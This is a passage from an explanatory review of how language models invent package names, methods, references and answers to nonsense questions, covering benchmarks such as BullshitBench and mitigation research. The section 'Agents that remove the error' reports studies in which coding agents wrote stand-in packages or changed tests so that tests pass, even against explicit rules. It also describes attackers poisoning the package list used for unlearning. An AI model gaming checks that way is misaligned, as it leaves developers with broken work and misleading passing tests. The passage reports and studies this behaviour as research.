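Spira and colleagues also tested Cursor, a coding assistant that can search the web, with three models and nine ways of asking for a repository. Of the 1,500 runs, 1,381 produced a usable address.

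| | Right repository | Wrong or nonexistent repository |
|---|---|---|
| Searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The repositories were too new to be in the models' training data, so the 99.1% is close to a worst case. The more general problem is that Cursor skipped the search in about a third of these runs, and small changes in wording affected how often. With the request "clone X", the Gemini and GPT models searched at least 94% of the time in the main test, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. With "print a shell command to clone X", Sonnet searched 80% of the time, Gemini 10% and GPT never. Searching also failed when several projects had similar names. For one repository, all three models were wrong about half the time even with a wording that worked well elsewhere.

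The evidence on packages is weaker. In *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding* (2025), Sean Park of the security company Trend Micro gave 100 web programming tasks to 11 models. He then gave the ten tasks that had produced the most invented packages to three coding agents. Claude Code and Codex invented roughly half as many packages as the models alone. Cursor, which Park had connected to live documentation and web search, invented the fewest, but still some. In some cases it recommended a JavaScript package for a Python project.

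It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the tools, because tasks chosen for their bad results tend to go better on a second try. Some of the names may also not have been invented by the models. Park counted `opentelemetry`, which is the correct module name for a real toolkit, and the tasks apparently required a library called "WaveSocket".

Web search doesn't help every model. In Fan and colleagues' programming conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse with it.

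A system can also check names without waiting for the model to search. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent that looks up every package in the model's answer. If one is missing, the agent asks again at a higher temperature, up to three times, and then passes the job to another model. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names as the model writes them and reports a rate of 0%. This is a form of constrained decoding, which suits package names better than method names because one list covers every package. Like any lookup, it fails once an attacker has registered the invented name.

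Agents may have fewer chances to invent a package than these tests imply. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests written by agents. Although 29.5% imported a library, only 1.3% (about 350) added a new dependency.

### Training a model to avoid invented names

Lookups have to happen every time the model writes code. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, instead change the model itself, using a method they call adaptive unlearning. They started with 20 Python requests that reliably produced invented packages, and repeated this loop:

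1. The model answers each request and lists the packages involved.
2. A program checks every name against a saved copy of PyPI's package list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented names less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model wrote before.
4. Once a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

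The third step minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

total penalty = 1.00 × real names + 1.25 × invented names + 1.00 × everything else

For an invented name, let r be its current probability divided by its probability in the original model. The penalty is log(1 + r^β), where β controls the strength of the effect. At the start, r is 1 and the penalty is 0.69. If β is 1 and the name becomes ten times less likely, the penalty falls to about 0.10, and making the name even less likely lowers the penalty only slightly. Gradient ascent, a simpler method, has no such limit and can damage a model's other abilities.

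| | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | DeepSeek-Coder 16B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages before | 21.23% | 27.75% |
| Invented packages after gradient ascent | 7.20% | 13.75% |
| Invented packages after adaptive unlearning | 2.56% | 6.13% |
| Average coding score before | 67.0% | 77.4% |
| Average coding score after adaptive unlearning | 68.6% | 73.2% |

The reduction is large, but all 40 test requests were rewordings of the 20 used in training. The test therefore shows that the effect carries over to new wording, but not whether it carries over to new tasks. The rewording step seems to have been important, since the rate stayed above 10% without it. The larger model also lost about four points on the coding tests. Gradient ascent did not damage coding scores in this experiment, so the advantage of the more complicated method is the further drop in invented names.

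The program checks only whether a name is on the list. In one example, the model learned to replace the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi` with `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. `uvicorn` is a sensible suggestion, but `wsgiref` is already part of Python, so nobody needs to install it.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by registering an invented name before developers save the list. The program then counts the name as real, and training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues warn that nothing in the training loop would reveal this, and advise developers to use a list checked for such packages. An older list would exclude recent attacks, but it would also exclude new, legitimate packages, which the program would then count as inventions. The danger is probably small for now, because people have registered few of the invented names that Churilov collected.

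### Running the code

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that programmers worry too much about invented methods, because code that calls one stops with an error as soon as someone runs it. The programmer can then fix the line or give the error to the model, and many agents do this automatically. A false statement in prose produces no such error, so a reader has to notice and check it.

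Willison is more concerned about code that runs but does the wrong thing than about invented names, and he advises programmers to try out everything a model writes. For those who see many invented names, he suggests switching models, giving the model a few dozen lines of example code, or choosing libraries that have been around for a while. The results on old and new repositories support that last suggestion.

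The house-price example fits his argument well. The invented `drop_outliers` wastes a minute or two of the programmer's time, while the real but unsuitable `dropna` could distort every later calculation.

A model may not always be able to fix the error. Eghbali and Pradel also tested De-Hallucinator on a system that uses GPT-3.5 to write software tests. The system already included the error message when it retried, but adding real function names to the prompt increased the number of hallucinated tests it repaired by 63%. This makes sense, because an error message identifies a wrong name but often doesn't include the right one. GPT-3.5 is very old, and newer models probably need less help.

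*To Run or Not to Run* (2026) studied newer agents that fix bugs. After running the code, Claude Code made further changes in 67.5% of cases and Codex in 31.0%. Many of the other fixes may have needed no changes, but the paper found that feedback from running the code often failed to produce a correct fix. These were ordinary bugs, which are usually harder to fix than a call to a missing method.

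Agents can also make mistakes in the commands they give to their own tools. *StateMirror* (2026) detected hallucinated tool calls in 79 of 475 runs by an agent using Qwen3.8. This shows that an agent can act on false assumptions even when it can run commands, though the figure does not measure invented library functions.

### Errors that come late or never

Willison's argument is weaker when the invented name doesn't cause an immediate error. Python looks for a method only when it reaches the line that calls it. A nightly script that calls `drop_outliers` only when a price is above $50 million might work for months, then fail on the first night with such a sale. Willison says he has regretted not testing rarely used branches, so his advice covers this case, but the error is not "instantly obvious". Static analysis might find it earlier.

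Slopsquatting, which Willison's post does not discuss, is a bigger exception because the package installs without an error. Among the registered names that Churilov had not published, the median time to registration was 89 days, so an install command that fails today could succeed three months later. This is rare, but it could do far more harm than a crashed program.

Agents can also leave problems that their tests don't detect. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) had three coding agents write programs and list the packages each one needed. The lists were often incomplete or included unnecessary packages, and functional tests did not catch this. On identical tasks, agreement between the agents' lists was as low as 7%. The agents listed the wrong packages rather than inventing names, but a program with an incomplete list can work on one computer and fail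 on another.

#### Agents that remove the error

An agent that sees an error may also get rid of it without solving the problem. If `drop_outliers` fails, the agent could fix this by writing its own function that removes prices above a sensible cut-off. But it could also write a function called `drop_outliers` that returns the table unchanged. The program would then run, but the absurd prices would still be there.

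*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents that had to set up software projects so that the projects' tests would pass. Each project needed a made-up package that the agents had no legitimate way to get, so if the tests passed, the agent must have written a stand-in for the package or changed the tests.

An existing agent called SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5-Plus, used a stand-in for a missing dependency in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule that prohibited stand-ins and told the agent to report the problem instead, but the agent still used one in 15 of 24 runs. In one of these, the model's reasoning text repeated the rule and then described the stand-in as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires".

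Matter also built a simpler agent to compare different instructions. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, so lower is better.

| What Matter added | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that also prohibits stand-ins | 2 | 0 |
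| A rule against stand-ins in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The rule and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

Giving the models a way to report the problem had no effect on its own, and neither model used it. A specific rule helped much more than a general one. With only the rule in the prompt, Qwen's other 13 runs continued to the 60-step limit, so Qwen usually avoided the stand-in but didn't stop. On a project they could set up properly, the agents succeeded every time under all of these conditions and never filed a false report.

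The experiment covered only two models and two missing packages, and the agents were told to make the tests pass, so it can't show how often this happens in normal work. It does show that passing tests are weak evidence when the agent can change the code the tests depend on.

The best combination of instructions also worked in SetupX, but only after Matter changed how the model issued its commands. With both changes, the number of runs with passing tests fell from 15 of 16 to none. In Repo2Run, another existing agent, the same changes left 13 of 16 runs with passing tests. That number fell to zero when Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt with one that put less emphasis on passing the tests.

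## How models answer technical questions that have no meaning

Unlike an invented method, which usually causes an error when somebody runs the code, a confident answer to a nonsense question causes no error and may contain no names that a reader could look up. Researchers therefore ask models questions that they know to be meaningless and grade whether the model objects.

### GPT-3 and "yo be real"

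In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (July 2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker put ordinary and nonsensical questions to GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to a small group of testers. GPT-3 only continued the text it received, so Lacker began each session with OpenAI's standard prompt of five sensible questions and answers, on subjects such as American presidents and the World Series. GPT-3 then answered many ordinary questions correctly, but it answered nonsense in the same style. To "How do you sporgle a morgle?" it replied, "You sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle." It also answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit.

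The prompt probably encouraged these replies, because all five sample questions had simple answers, which made another simple answer the most likely continuation. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt to describe a conversation with "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples of nonsense. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, a follow-up post, tested a longer version of this prompt. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions, including "How much does red weigh?", and missed only "How do I calculate the volume of a square?"

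GPT-3 also rejected 7 of 36 sensible questions. Five asked for information it could not have had, such as the password to a Google founder's email. Other rejections seem to have come from the wording of the prompt. One of the prompt's sample nonsense questions mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then answered "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" with "yo be real".

Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating common questions from unusual ones rather than meaningful ones from meaningless ones. With a similar prompt, GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" both when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and when he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions make sense, and the answer to the second is almost certainly yes. Davis asked only a few dozen questions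 and concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable.

### BullshitBench

The benchmark that Gostev described in his conference talk is called BullshitBench. Its second version, from 2026, has 100 nonsense questions. *BullshitBench v2*, Gostev's project page on the code-sharing site GitHub (under the account petergpt), lists 40 questions about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev built them using 13 techniques, with names such as "plausible nonexistent framework", "misapplied mechanism" and "specificity trap". One question asks for the principle of "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases under heavy load, although "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach.

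Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. Each gives 2 points for clear pushback, 1 for partial recognition and 0 for accepting the nonsense. The final score is the average of the three grades.

#### One question in detail

A legal question in the set concerns the "per-paragraph fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and company directors have one when they make decisions for the company. A board resolution is the written record of such a decision. The duty applies to what the directors do, so there is no amount of it in each paragraph to measure.

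A good reply would say that the question has no meaning and stop there. Claude Sonnet did this with the question about indentation style and release frequency, replying that nobody could meaningfully measure the effect. When asked about fiduciary intensity, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that it "is not a standard legal term, but we can define it". It defined the term as the degree to which a paragraph requires good faith, prudence and loyalty from the board, and built a scoring framework on that definition. The framework would look plausible in a report to the board, but the model had made up the quantity it scores. All three judges gave the reply 0.

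#### Results

Arena published results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of responses that clearly pushed back ranged from 2% to 91%.

| Developer | Best result | Some other results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91% | Claude Opus 4.1, 43% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5, 78% | |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 with several agents, 67% | Grok 4.20 with one agent, 56% |
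| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 48% | o3, 26%; GPT-4o, 12%; GPT-4o-mini, 2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 48% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 37%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20% |

DeepSeek V3.2 got 13%, Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 got 4% and Mistral Large got 2%. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the difference between 48% and 56% could be chance, but the difference between 48% and 91% could not. Arena's summary contains a mistake, since it lists Claude models in the top 11 places, with scores down to 74%, but reports 78% for Qwen 3.5, which would put Qwen in the top 11.

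By May 7, 2026, the project page covered 156 configurations. The newest was the chat version of GPT-5.5, which clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly objected to 39 and accepted 27. It clearly pushed back less often than GPT-5.4, but still raised some objection to almost three-quarters of the questions.

Model size doesn't explain the differences in score well. Arena reports that larger models tend to score higher, but Gostev said in his talk that he saw no clear pattern among the open models and that the sample was small. Qwen 3.5, which has 397 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did far better than DeepSeek V3.2, which has 685 billion. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense. This seems right, given how much Anthropic's scores rose between Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the results don't show what kind of training is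 responsible.

Models don't seem to learn to handle nonsense questions well just by imitating a model that does. Anthropic has said that three Chinese developers trained models on large numbers of Claude's replies, with MiniMax using more than 13 million exchanges. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique on an independent blog, found that these developers' models averaged 0.646 out of 2, against 0.656 for models with no known link to Claude. One possible reason is that few of the copied exchanges began with a nonsense question.

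#### Software compared with other fields

Software makes up 40% of the questions, so it affects the total score much more than any other field. It is also the only field with enough questions to measure a single model with much precision. Law and medicine have 15 questions each, so a model's score near 50% in either field has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. A model that rejects 60% of the software questions and 40% of the legal ones may be equally good at both.

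According to Ashita Orbis, Anthropic's models and the models trained on Claude's replies, as a group, had a higher average than the unrelated models on all 100 questions, so their lead isn't confined to software.

Arena users see replies from two anonymous models and can mark both as bad. Gostev said the share of such votes on expert-level software prompts fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026, while medicine, finance and law improved much less. These votes cover every kind of fault in a reply, so they don't show that models accept more nonsense in law than in software. Gostev also warned that users' questions have become harder.

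Meaningless advice is easier to detect when it is about software. Someone who tries to calibrate a database's "pyloric resonance" will look for the setting and find that it doesn't exist, whereas an invented "fiduciary intensity score" can go into a report without causing any error.

### What the grades reward

The blogger Ashita Orbis examined 8,000 replies from 80 configurations. Orbis at first suspected that the judges were favouring Claude, but found that this was wrong. Orbis discloses that the analysis relied on Claude Code, which runs on models from the family at the top of the leaderboard.

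The main criticism of the benchmark is that its judges grade how a model replies, not whether it detected the nonsense, even though the charts have titles such as "Detection Rate by Model". The judges are instructed to give 0 to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers. A model that recognises the problem but answers anyway can therefore get the same grade as one that doesn't recognise it.

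To see how often this happens, Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 failing replies for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept", and found them in 194 (6%). The true share may be higher, because passing replies must have objected in some way, yet only about a third of them used these phrases. Another 19% of the failing replies used words such as "metaphor" or "analogy", but these words are poor evidence of detection. One reply used "metaphor" to reject the question, while another said it loved the metaphor and started calculating. Such words were also almost twice as common in failing replies as in passing ones.

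Ashita Orbis then worked out what would happen if the 194 replies had received 1 point instead of 0.

| Developer | Average score (out of 2) | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.352 | 1.364 |
| OpenAI | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.677 |
| DeepSeek | 0.428 | 0.483 |
| Baidu | 0.267 | 0.327 |

The gaps between developers hardly change. Even if the search missed two-thirds of such replies and each developer's gain were three times as large, Google would have about 0.78 and Anthropic about 1.39. The criticism of the chart titles is correct, but it doesn't account for why some developers' models do so much better than others.

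#### How far the judges agree

The judges disagreed fairly often, with at least one differing from the others on 30% of the replies. Ashita Orbis' *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, a companion post, measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha is 0.664 if the three grades are treated as unrelated labels, just under the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. It is 0.796 if a disagreement between neighbouring grades counts as less serious than one between 0 and 2, just under the usual standard of 0.8 for reliable data.

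Much of the disagreement between judges probably comes from the middle grade, partial recognition. The Gemini judge gave this grade to 5% of replies, the GPT judge to 19% and the Claude judge to 22%. The line between partial recognition and accepted nonsense therefore depends a lot on the judge.

The GPT judge also scored OpenAI's models 0.261 points higher than the other two judges did. This raises OpenAI's average by about 0.09, which is small compared with the 0.58 gap between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Claude judge was slightly harsher on Anthropic's models than the other two were, so self-preference by that judge can't explain Anthropic's lead. All three judges could still share a preference for one style of reply. Gostev said he had read many of the replies himself and thought the grading worked.

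#### What the user takes away

Ashita Orbis also gives a good argument for the benchmark's approach. If someone asks about a made-up medical concept, and the model mentions a problem with the term but still describes a treatment, the person may follow it. Whether the model detected the problem then makes no difference to them. The judges are therefore instructed to assess whether the user would "walk away still believing the nonsensical premise".

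This is a convincing reason to give the fiduciary intensity reply a 0, since it expressed doubt for half a sentence and then presented a whole scoring framework. The reasoning is weaker for replies that clearly reject the premise and then help with what the user probably meant. For example, someone who asks about the tensile strength of a marketing plan may want to know how well the plan would survive a budget cut. A reply could explain that plans have no tensile strength and then discuss budget cuts. It would not leave the user with a false belief, but it might not count as clear pushback under Arena's definition, because the model did not decline to engage. A model with a low share of clear pushback may therefore still have given some good replies.

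#### The need for sensible questions

All 100 questions in the benchmark are nonsense, so a model that rejected every question would score 100%. GPT-3's objections to questions about rainbows show that a model can reject nonsense and still be bad at recognising it. Nothing suggests that Claude gets its scores by rejecting questions indiscriminately, but the benchmark couldn't detect it if it did.

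*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model gave confident answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that does not exist. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so the problem is its near-total willingness to answer. Small models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families did much better in the same test, confidently answering about 26%, 13% and 7% of the false-premise questions.

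### Why more reasoning can lower the score

Many models can write more reasoning text before they answer. This usually helps with difficult problems, but it doesn't reliably help on BullshitBench. Arena found that several model families did worse with reasoning turned on. Ashita Orbis made 25 comparisons, each of one model at two reasoning levels. More reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no significant difference in 6.

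The last column below converts the average change into questions that move all the way from accepted nonsense to clear pushback, or back.

| Developer | Average change (scale of 0 to 2) | Equivalent change out of 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +0.043 | 2 more |
| OpenAI | −0.088 | 4 fewer |
| Google | −0.098 | 5 fewer |
| Moonshot | −0.273 | 14 fewer |

These changes are small for every developer except Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Each configuration answered each question only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The data are stronger evidence that extra reasoning does not help than that it does serious harm.

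Gostev bases his explanation on the reasoning text of GPT-5.4. He found that the model often questioned the premise in one line and then spent 20 paragraphs trying to solve the problem. Sometimes it concluded that the question might not make sense and still tried to answer it. He suspects that OpenAI trained the model heavily to complete tasks and hardly ever to decline them, though he said he didn't know for sure. He has seen something similar with coding agents. When he accidentally gave one a task that belonged to a different project, it did something anyway.

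#### The objection about length

Ashita Orbis suggests that the grading causes much of the effect. The judges consider whether the answer "dominates" the pushback, which could penalize long replies. With more reasoning, Claude's replies became 47 characters shorter on average, while other models' replies became 155 characters longer. Across the 25 pairs, scores tended to fall when replies got longer, with a correlation of −0.379.

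This is fairly weak support. A correlation of that size means changes in length account for about 14% of the variation in score changes. The other models' replies were already about 4,000 characters long, so another 155 characters adds roughly one sentence to a full page.

Accepting a nonsense question could also make a reply longer, rather than the reverse. Models unrelated to Claude wrote nearly twice as much when they accepted a nonsense question as when they rejected one. If reasoning leads such a model to accept more nonsense, its replies will get longer on average even if the judges ignore length.

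On one legal question, Gemini 3 Pro's reply without reasoning opened with "There is zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning, its reply called the question "a magnificent question" and built an answer from cognitive fluency theory, signalling theory and the psychology of litigation. All three judges gave that reply 0. Ashita Orbis, however, thinks it showed a deeper understanding of why the premise fails. But someone who is told their question is magnificent will probably believe that it made sense, so the 0 seems fair. The first reply was more than 3,000 characters long, so a long reply can still get full marks if it begins with a clear objection.

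#### Evidence from other tests

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect without using BullshitBench's grading. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some of the questions rest on false premises, while others leave out necessary details or ask about things that nobody knows. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training focuses on. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones.

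This makes it less likely that the effect on BullshitBench is due only to length. However, Kirichenko and colleagues examined the effect of training a model to reason, while most BullshitBench comparisons are between different amounts of reasoning by the same model. Their questions also cover much more than nonsense, and the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) supports Gostev's reading of the reasoning text. It finds that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often don't acknowledge when it can't. On this account, the fault is mainly in how models use this signal, and developers could fix it by rewarding them for expressing doubt when the signal indicates that a problem is unsolvable.

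*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model's confidence in its answer always helps identify flawed questions. It tested five models on 1,000 real questions posted on Reddit, half of which contained a false assumption. The paper measured the probability that a randomly chosen sound question gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen flawed one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The five models scored between 0.49 and 0.58.

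Directly asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, whether the premise of each question was sound didn't help much either. Its average score was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for flawed ones.

The paper's method separated answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly on an older question set, SelfAware, with scores of 0.97–0.99. Most of that success was specific to SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in genre and vocabulary. A test can therefore appear to show that a model detects flawed questions when it only detects their style. BullshitBench's questions use ordinary professional language, so they are probably closer to the Reddit questions in this respect.

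*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) gave models made-up premises that were equally coherent and equally unsupported, only some of which were useful for the task. The models adopted the useful ones and reasoned fluently from them. For example, suppose a user asks how much timber to order and mentions an invented "standard grain allowance" of 12%. The calculation needs a percentage, so the model may add 12% to the order. The model would be less likely to adopt the allowance if it had no role in the calculation.

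This finding could explain why models answer nonsense questions fluently. For example, a request to score each paragraph's "fiduciary intensity" supplies a quantity, a unit and a task, which is enough for a model to start writing. More reasoning then lets the model work out more of the details. The paper's experiments did not include BullshitBench's questions, so applying its finding to them is a guess. Training on human approval may also contribute if raters prefer full answers over objections to the question.

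### Invented terms and meaningless combinations

Invented things and meaningless combinations are different problems, though studies of false premises often put them in the same test. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline questions that a supplied text can't answer, has a separate category for each. One example in its "phantom product" category is a question about how many Model Z cars a company sold, when, according to the text, the company never released it. An example in its "category swap" category is "What color is *sadness*?"

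The Model Z could have existed, and sales records would show whether it did, but no record could show what colour sadness is. RefusalBench treats the category swap as the more severe flaw, but a severe flaw can still be hard to notice in a question full of professional vocabulary. The question about fiduciary intensity contains the same mistake as "What colour is sadness?", but it doesn't sound odd to someone outside the field.

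The difference also affects how researchers can build a test. *PhantomBench* (2026) makes up terms by combining words, or parts of words, from real ones, then discards any that appear in a huge collection of web text. A program can run this check on thousands of terms, much like checking package names against a registry. The same check wouldn't work for nonsense questions, because most sensible questions don't appear word for word on the web either. Someone who knows the subject has to judge each one.

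#### Fabricated details in medical cases

In the best-known experiment with invented terms, published in August 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave six models 300 short patient cases written by doctors. Each case contained one fabricated disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives "renal stormblood rebound echo" as an example. Like `drop_outliers`, the term combines familiar parts in a plausible way.

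A model failed if it endorsed the fabricated detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. It passed if it expressed doubt, pointed out a possible error or just left the detail out. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports an average failure rate of 66%. The best model, GPT-4o, failed 53% of the time, and the worst, a smaller model derived from DeepSeek, failed in about 83% of cases. (The article also gives 50% as the lowest rate, which doesn't fit with 53% for the best model.)

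According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, the researchers then repeated the test with an extra line in the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. The average failure rate fell to 44% and GPT-4o's to 23%. A senior author said that the reminder cut errors "nearly in half", but the average reduction was only a third, while GPT-4o's was larger than the quote suggests.

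Lowering the temperature made no real difference, as one would expect if the failures weren't random. When a doctor's note mentions a stormblood echo, the most likely continuation may well be an explanation of it.

These rates can't be compared with BullshitBench's. The medical study was more lenient in one way, since a reply could pass by ignoring the fabricated detail. But its fabricated terms may have been harder to spot, because each came with a realistic patient history that gave the model plenty of real material to discuss. The models it tested are also old, and newer ones may do much better.

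It is unclear how often such a case would come up in a hospital. A review of similar studies, *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, classes the experiment as unlike real use because it relied on intentional misrepresentation. The researchers who ran the experiment reply in effect that a typing error, an old note copied forward or a misheard symptom could put a false detail into a real record. They could, but such accidents would more often put a real term in the wrong place than create a new disease. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether models question unfamiliar terms than of how often doctors would get bad advice.

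A hospital could catch many invented terms by checking each one against a medical dictionary before the model answers, though this would miss meaningless combinations of real terms. A reminder in the prompt doesn't depend on a dictionary, so it could in principle help with both problems. But Davis's results with GPT-3 suggest that the hospital should first test whether the reminder also makes the model doubt real but rare diseases.

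## Invented references, court cases and actions

Some fabrications outside code are about as easy to check as a package name. Researchers have used article indexes, court rulings and other records to count invented references and cases, and to catch models reporting work they did not do.

### Invented references in published papers

The largest count comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026), which audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers come from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from three servers where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

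The audit looks for titles that do not exist. The paper's supplement, *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, gives the rules:

1. A program extracts the title of each reference and searches for it in two large databases of academic work, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The match can be loose. For example, a title counts as found if it differs from a real one by three characters or fewer. This step finds 95.1% of the references.
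2. For the rest, GPT-4o-mini discards anything that is not an academic work, such as a news article, and extracts the title again in case the program got it wrong. After a second search, 1.54% of references are still missing.
3. The researchers look for these in Google Scholar. A reference counts as real if Google Scholar lists the work itself, or if the title turns up in at least three other entries.

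Some references fail all three steps without being invented. A small, fairly steady share failed before ChatGPT existed, because of garbled titles, obscure journals and similar problems. Zhao and colleagues therefore use November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, as a baseline and attribute only the increase since then to language models. Suppose 0.3% of references failed in that month and 0.7% fail now. Out of 100,000 references now, 700 would fail, and an estimated 400 of those would be invented by models, though the method doesn't identify which ones.

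These are the estimates for August 2025:

| Source of papers | Invented references | Number in the month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025. That number is less precise than it looks, because they estimated the last months of the year from a growth curve fitted to the earlier ones. Also, nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random 10% of papers and seem to have multiplied the result by ten.

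#### Where they cluster

Social science and computer science have the highest rates. Across arXiv subfields, the rate is higher where more abstracts look AI-written. The correlation is moderate (0.441) and accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields, but individual papers show the same pattern.

Papers by one author or a small team have more invented references than papers by large teams. Papers with invented references also tend to have less experienced authors. Before 2023, the last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers than the last authors on similar papers without invented references. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. It had largely closed by 2025, because the affected papers' authors were publishing much more than before.

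Invented references usually seem to come from authors who accept some of a model's suggestions without looking them up, rather than from a few papers that a model wrote almost entirely. The share of arXiv papers with a few missing references (up to 10%) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half of their references missing rose by only 0.1 points.

Author names in the invented references are less likely than usual to match a real researcher, but the researchers they do match have 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references. This fits the way models build names from familiar parts, since prominent researchers' names appear more often in training text.

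Reviewers and moderators catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in submissions to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not normally check reference lists. In bioRxiv papers that later appeared in journals, about 85% of the invented references remained after peer review.

Audits of single fields have found similar increases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented. The largest conference in that field had 3 invented references in its 2025 proceedings and 17 in 2026.

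#### Why the estimate is conservative

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, mainly because they check only titles and count doubtful ones as real. A reference with a real title and made-up authors counts as real, as does an invented reference whose title has been copied into three other entries. They also leave out the 18% of references that have no title, and the four collections cover only part of the scientific literature.

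Models produce many mixed references, which such a check can miss. According to *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), another researcher examined 100 faulty references from a leading machine learning conference and classed only 66 as complete inventions. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, describes a reference to a real paper on the Self-Refine method. The reference had the correct identification number, but its authors were invented and "with GPT-4" had been added to the title. Looking up the number would confirm that the paper exists, and the audit's loose title matching would probably accept the altered title.

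Errors in extracting references can also inflate an audit's count. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers could not be traced. In November, İlter withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14%, or 13 invented references among 9,012. The first version had used software to read the references from PDF files, and the software often damaged them, for example by adding stray text to the end of an identification number so that it no longer worked. None of the references first reported as untraceable was invented, and 9 of the 13 invented references were in papers from which the software had extracted no references at all.

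Zhao and colleagues also used software to read some references from PDFs, but their baseline should remove most of the resulting errors, since the software would have made them before 2022 too. The baseline doesn't correct for ordinary errors that became more common after 2022. As a check, eight students looked up 100 missing references from each collection, and the share they judged to be invented was consistent with the estimates. With samples of 100, this check could detect only a large error in the estimates.

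Another audit found a much lower rate in biomedicine. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes a letter to *The Lancet* from a group led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. The group found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% implies about one invented reference for every seven papers, because the PubMed Central papers they examined have about 51 references each.

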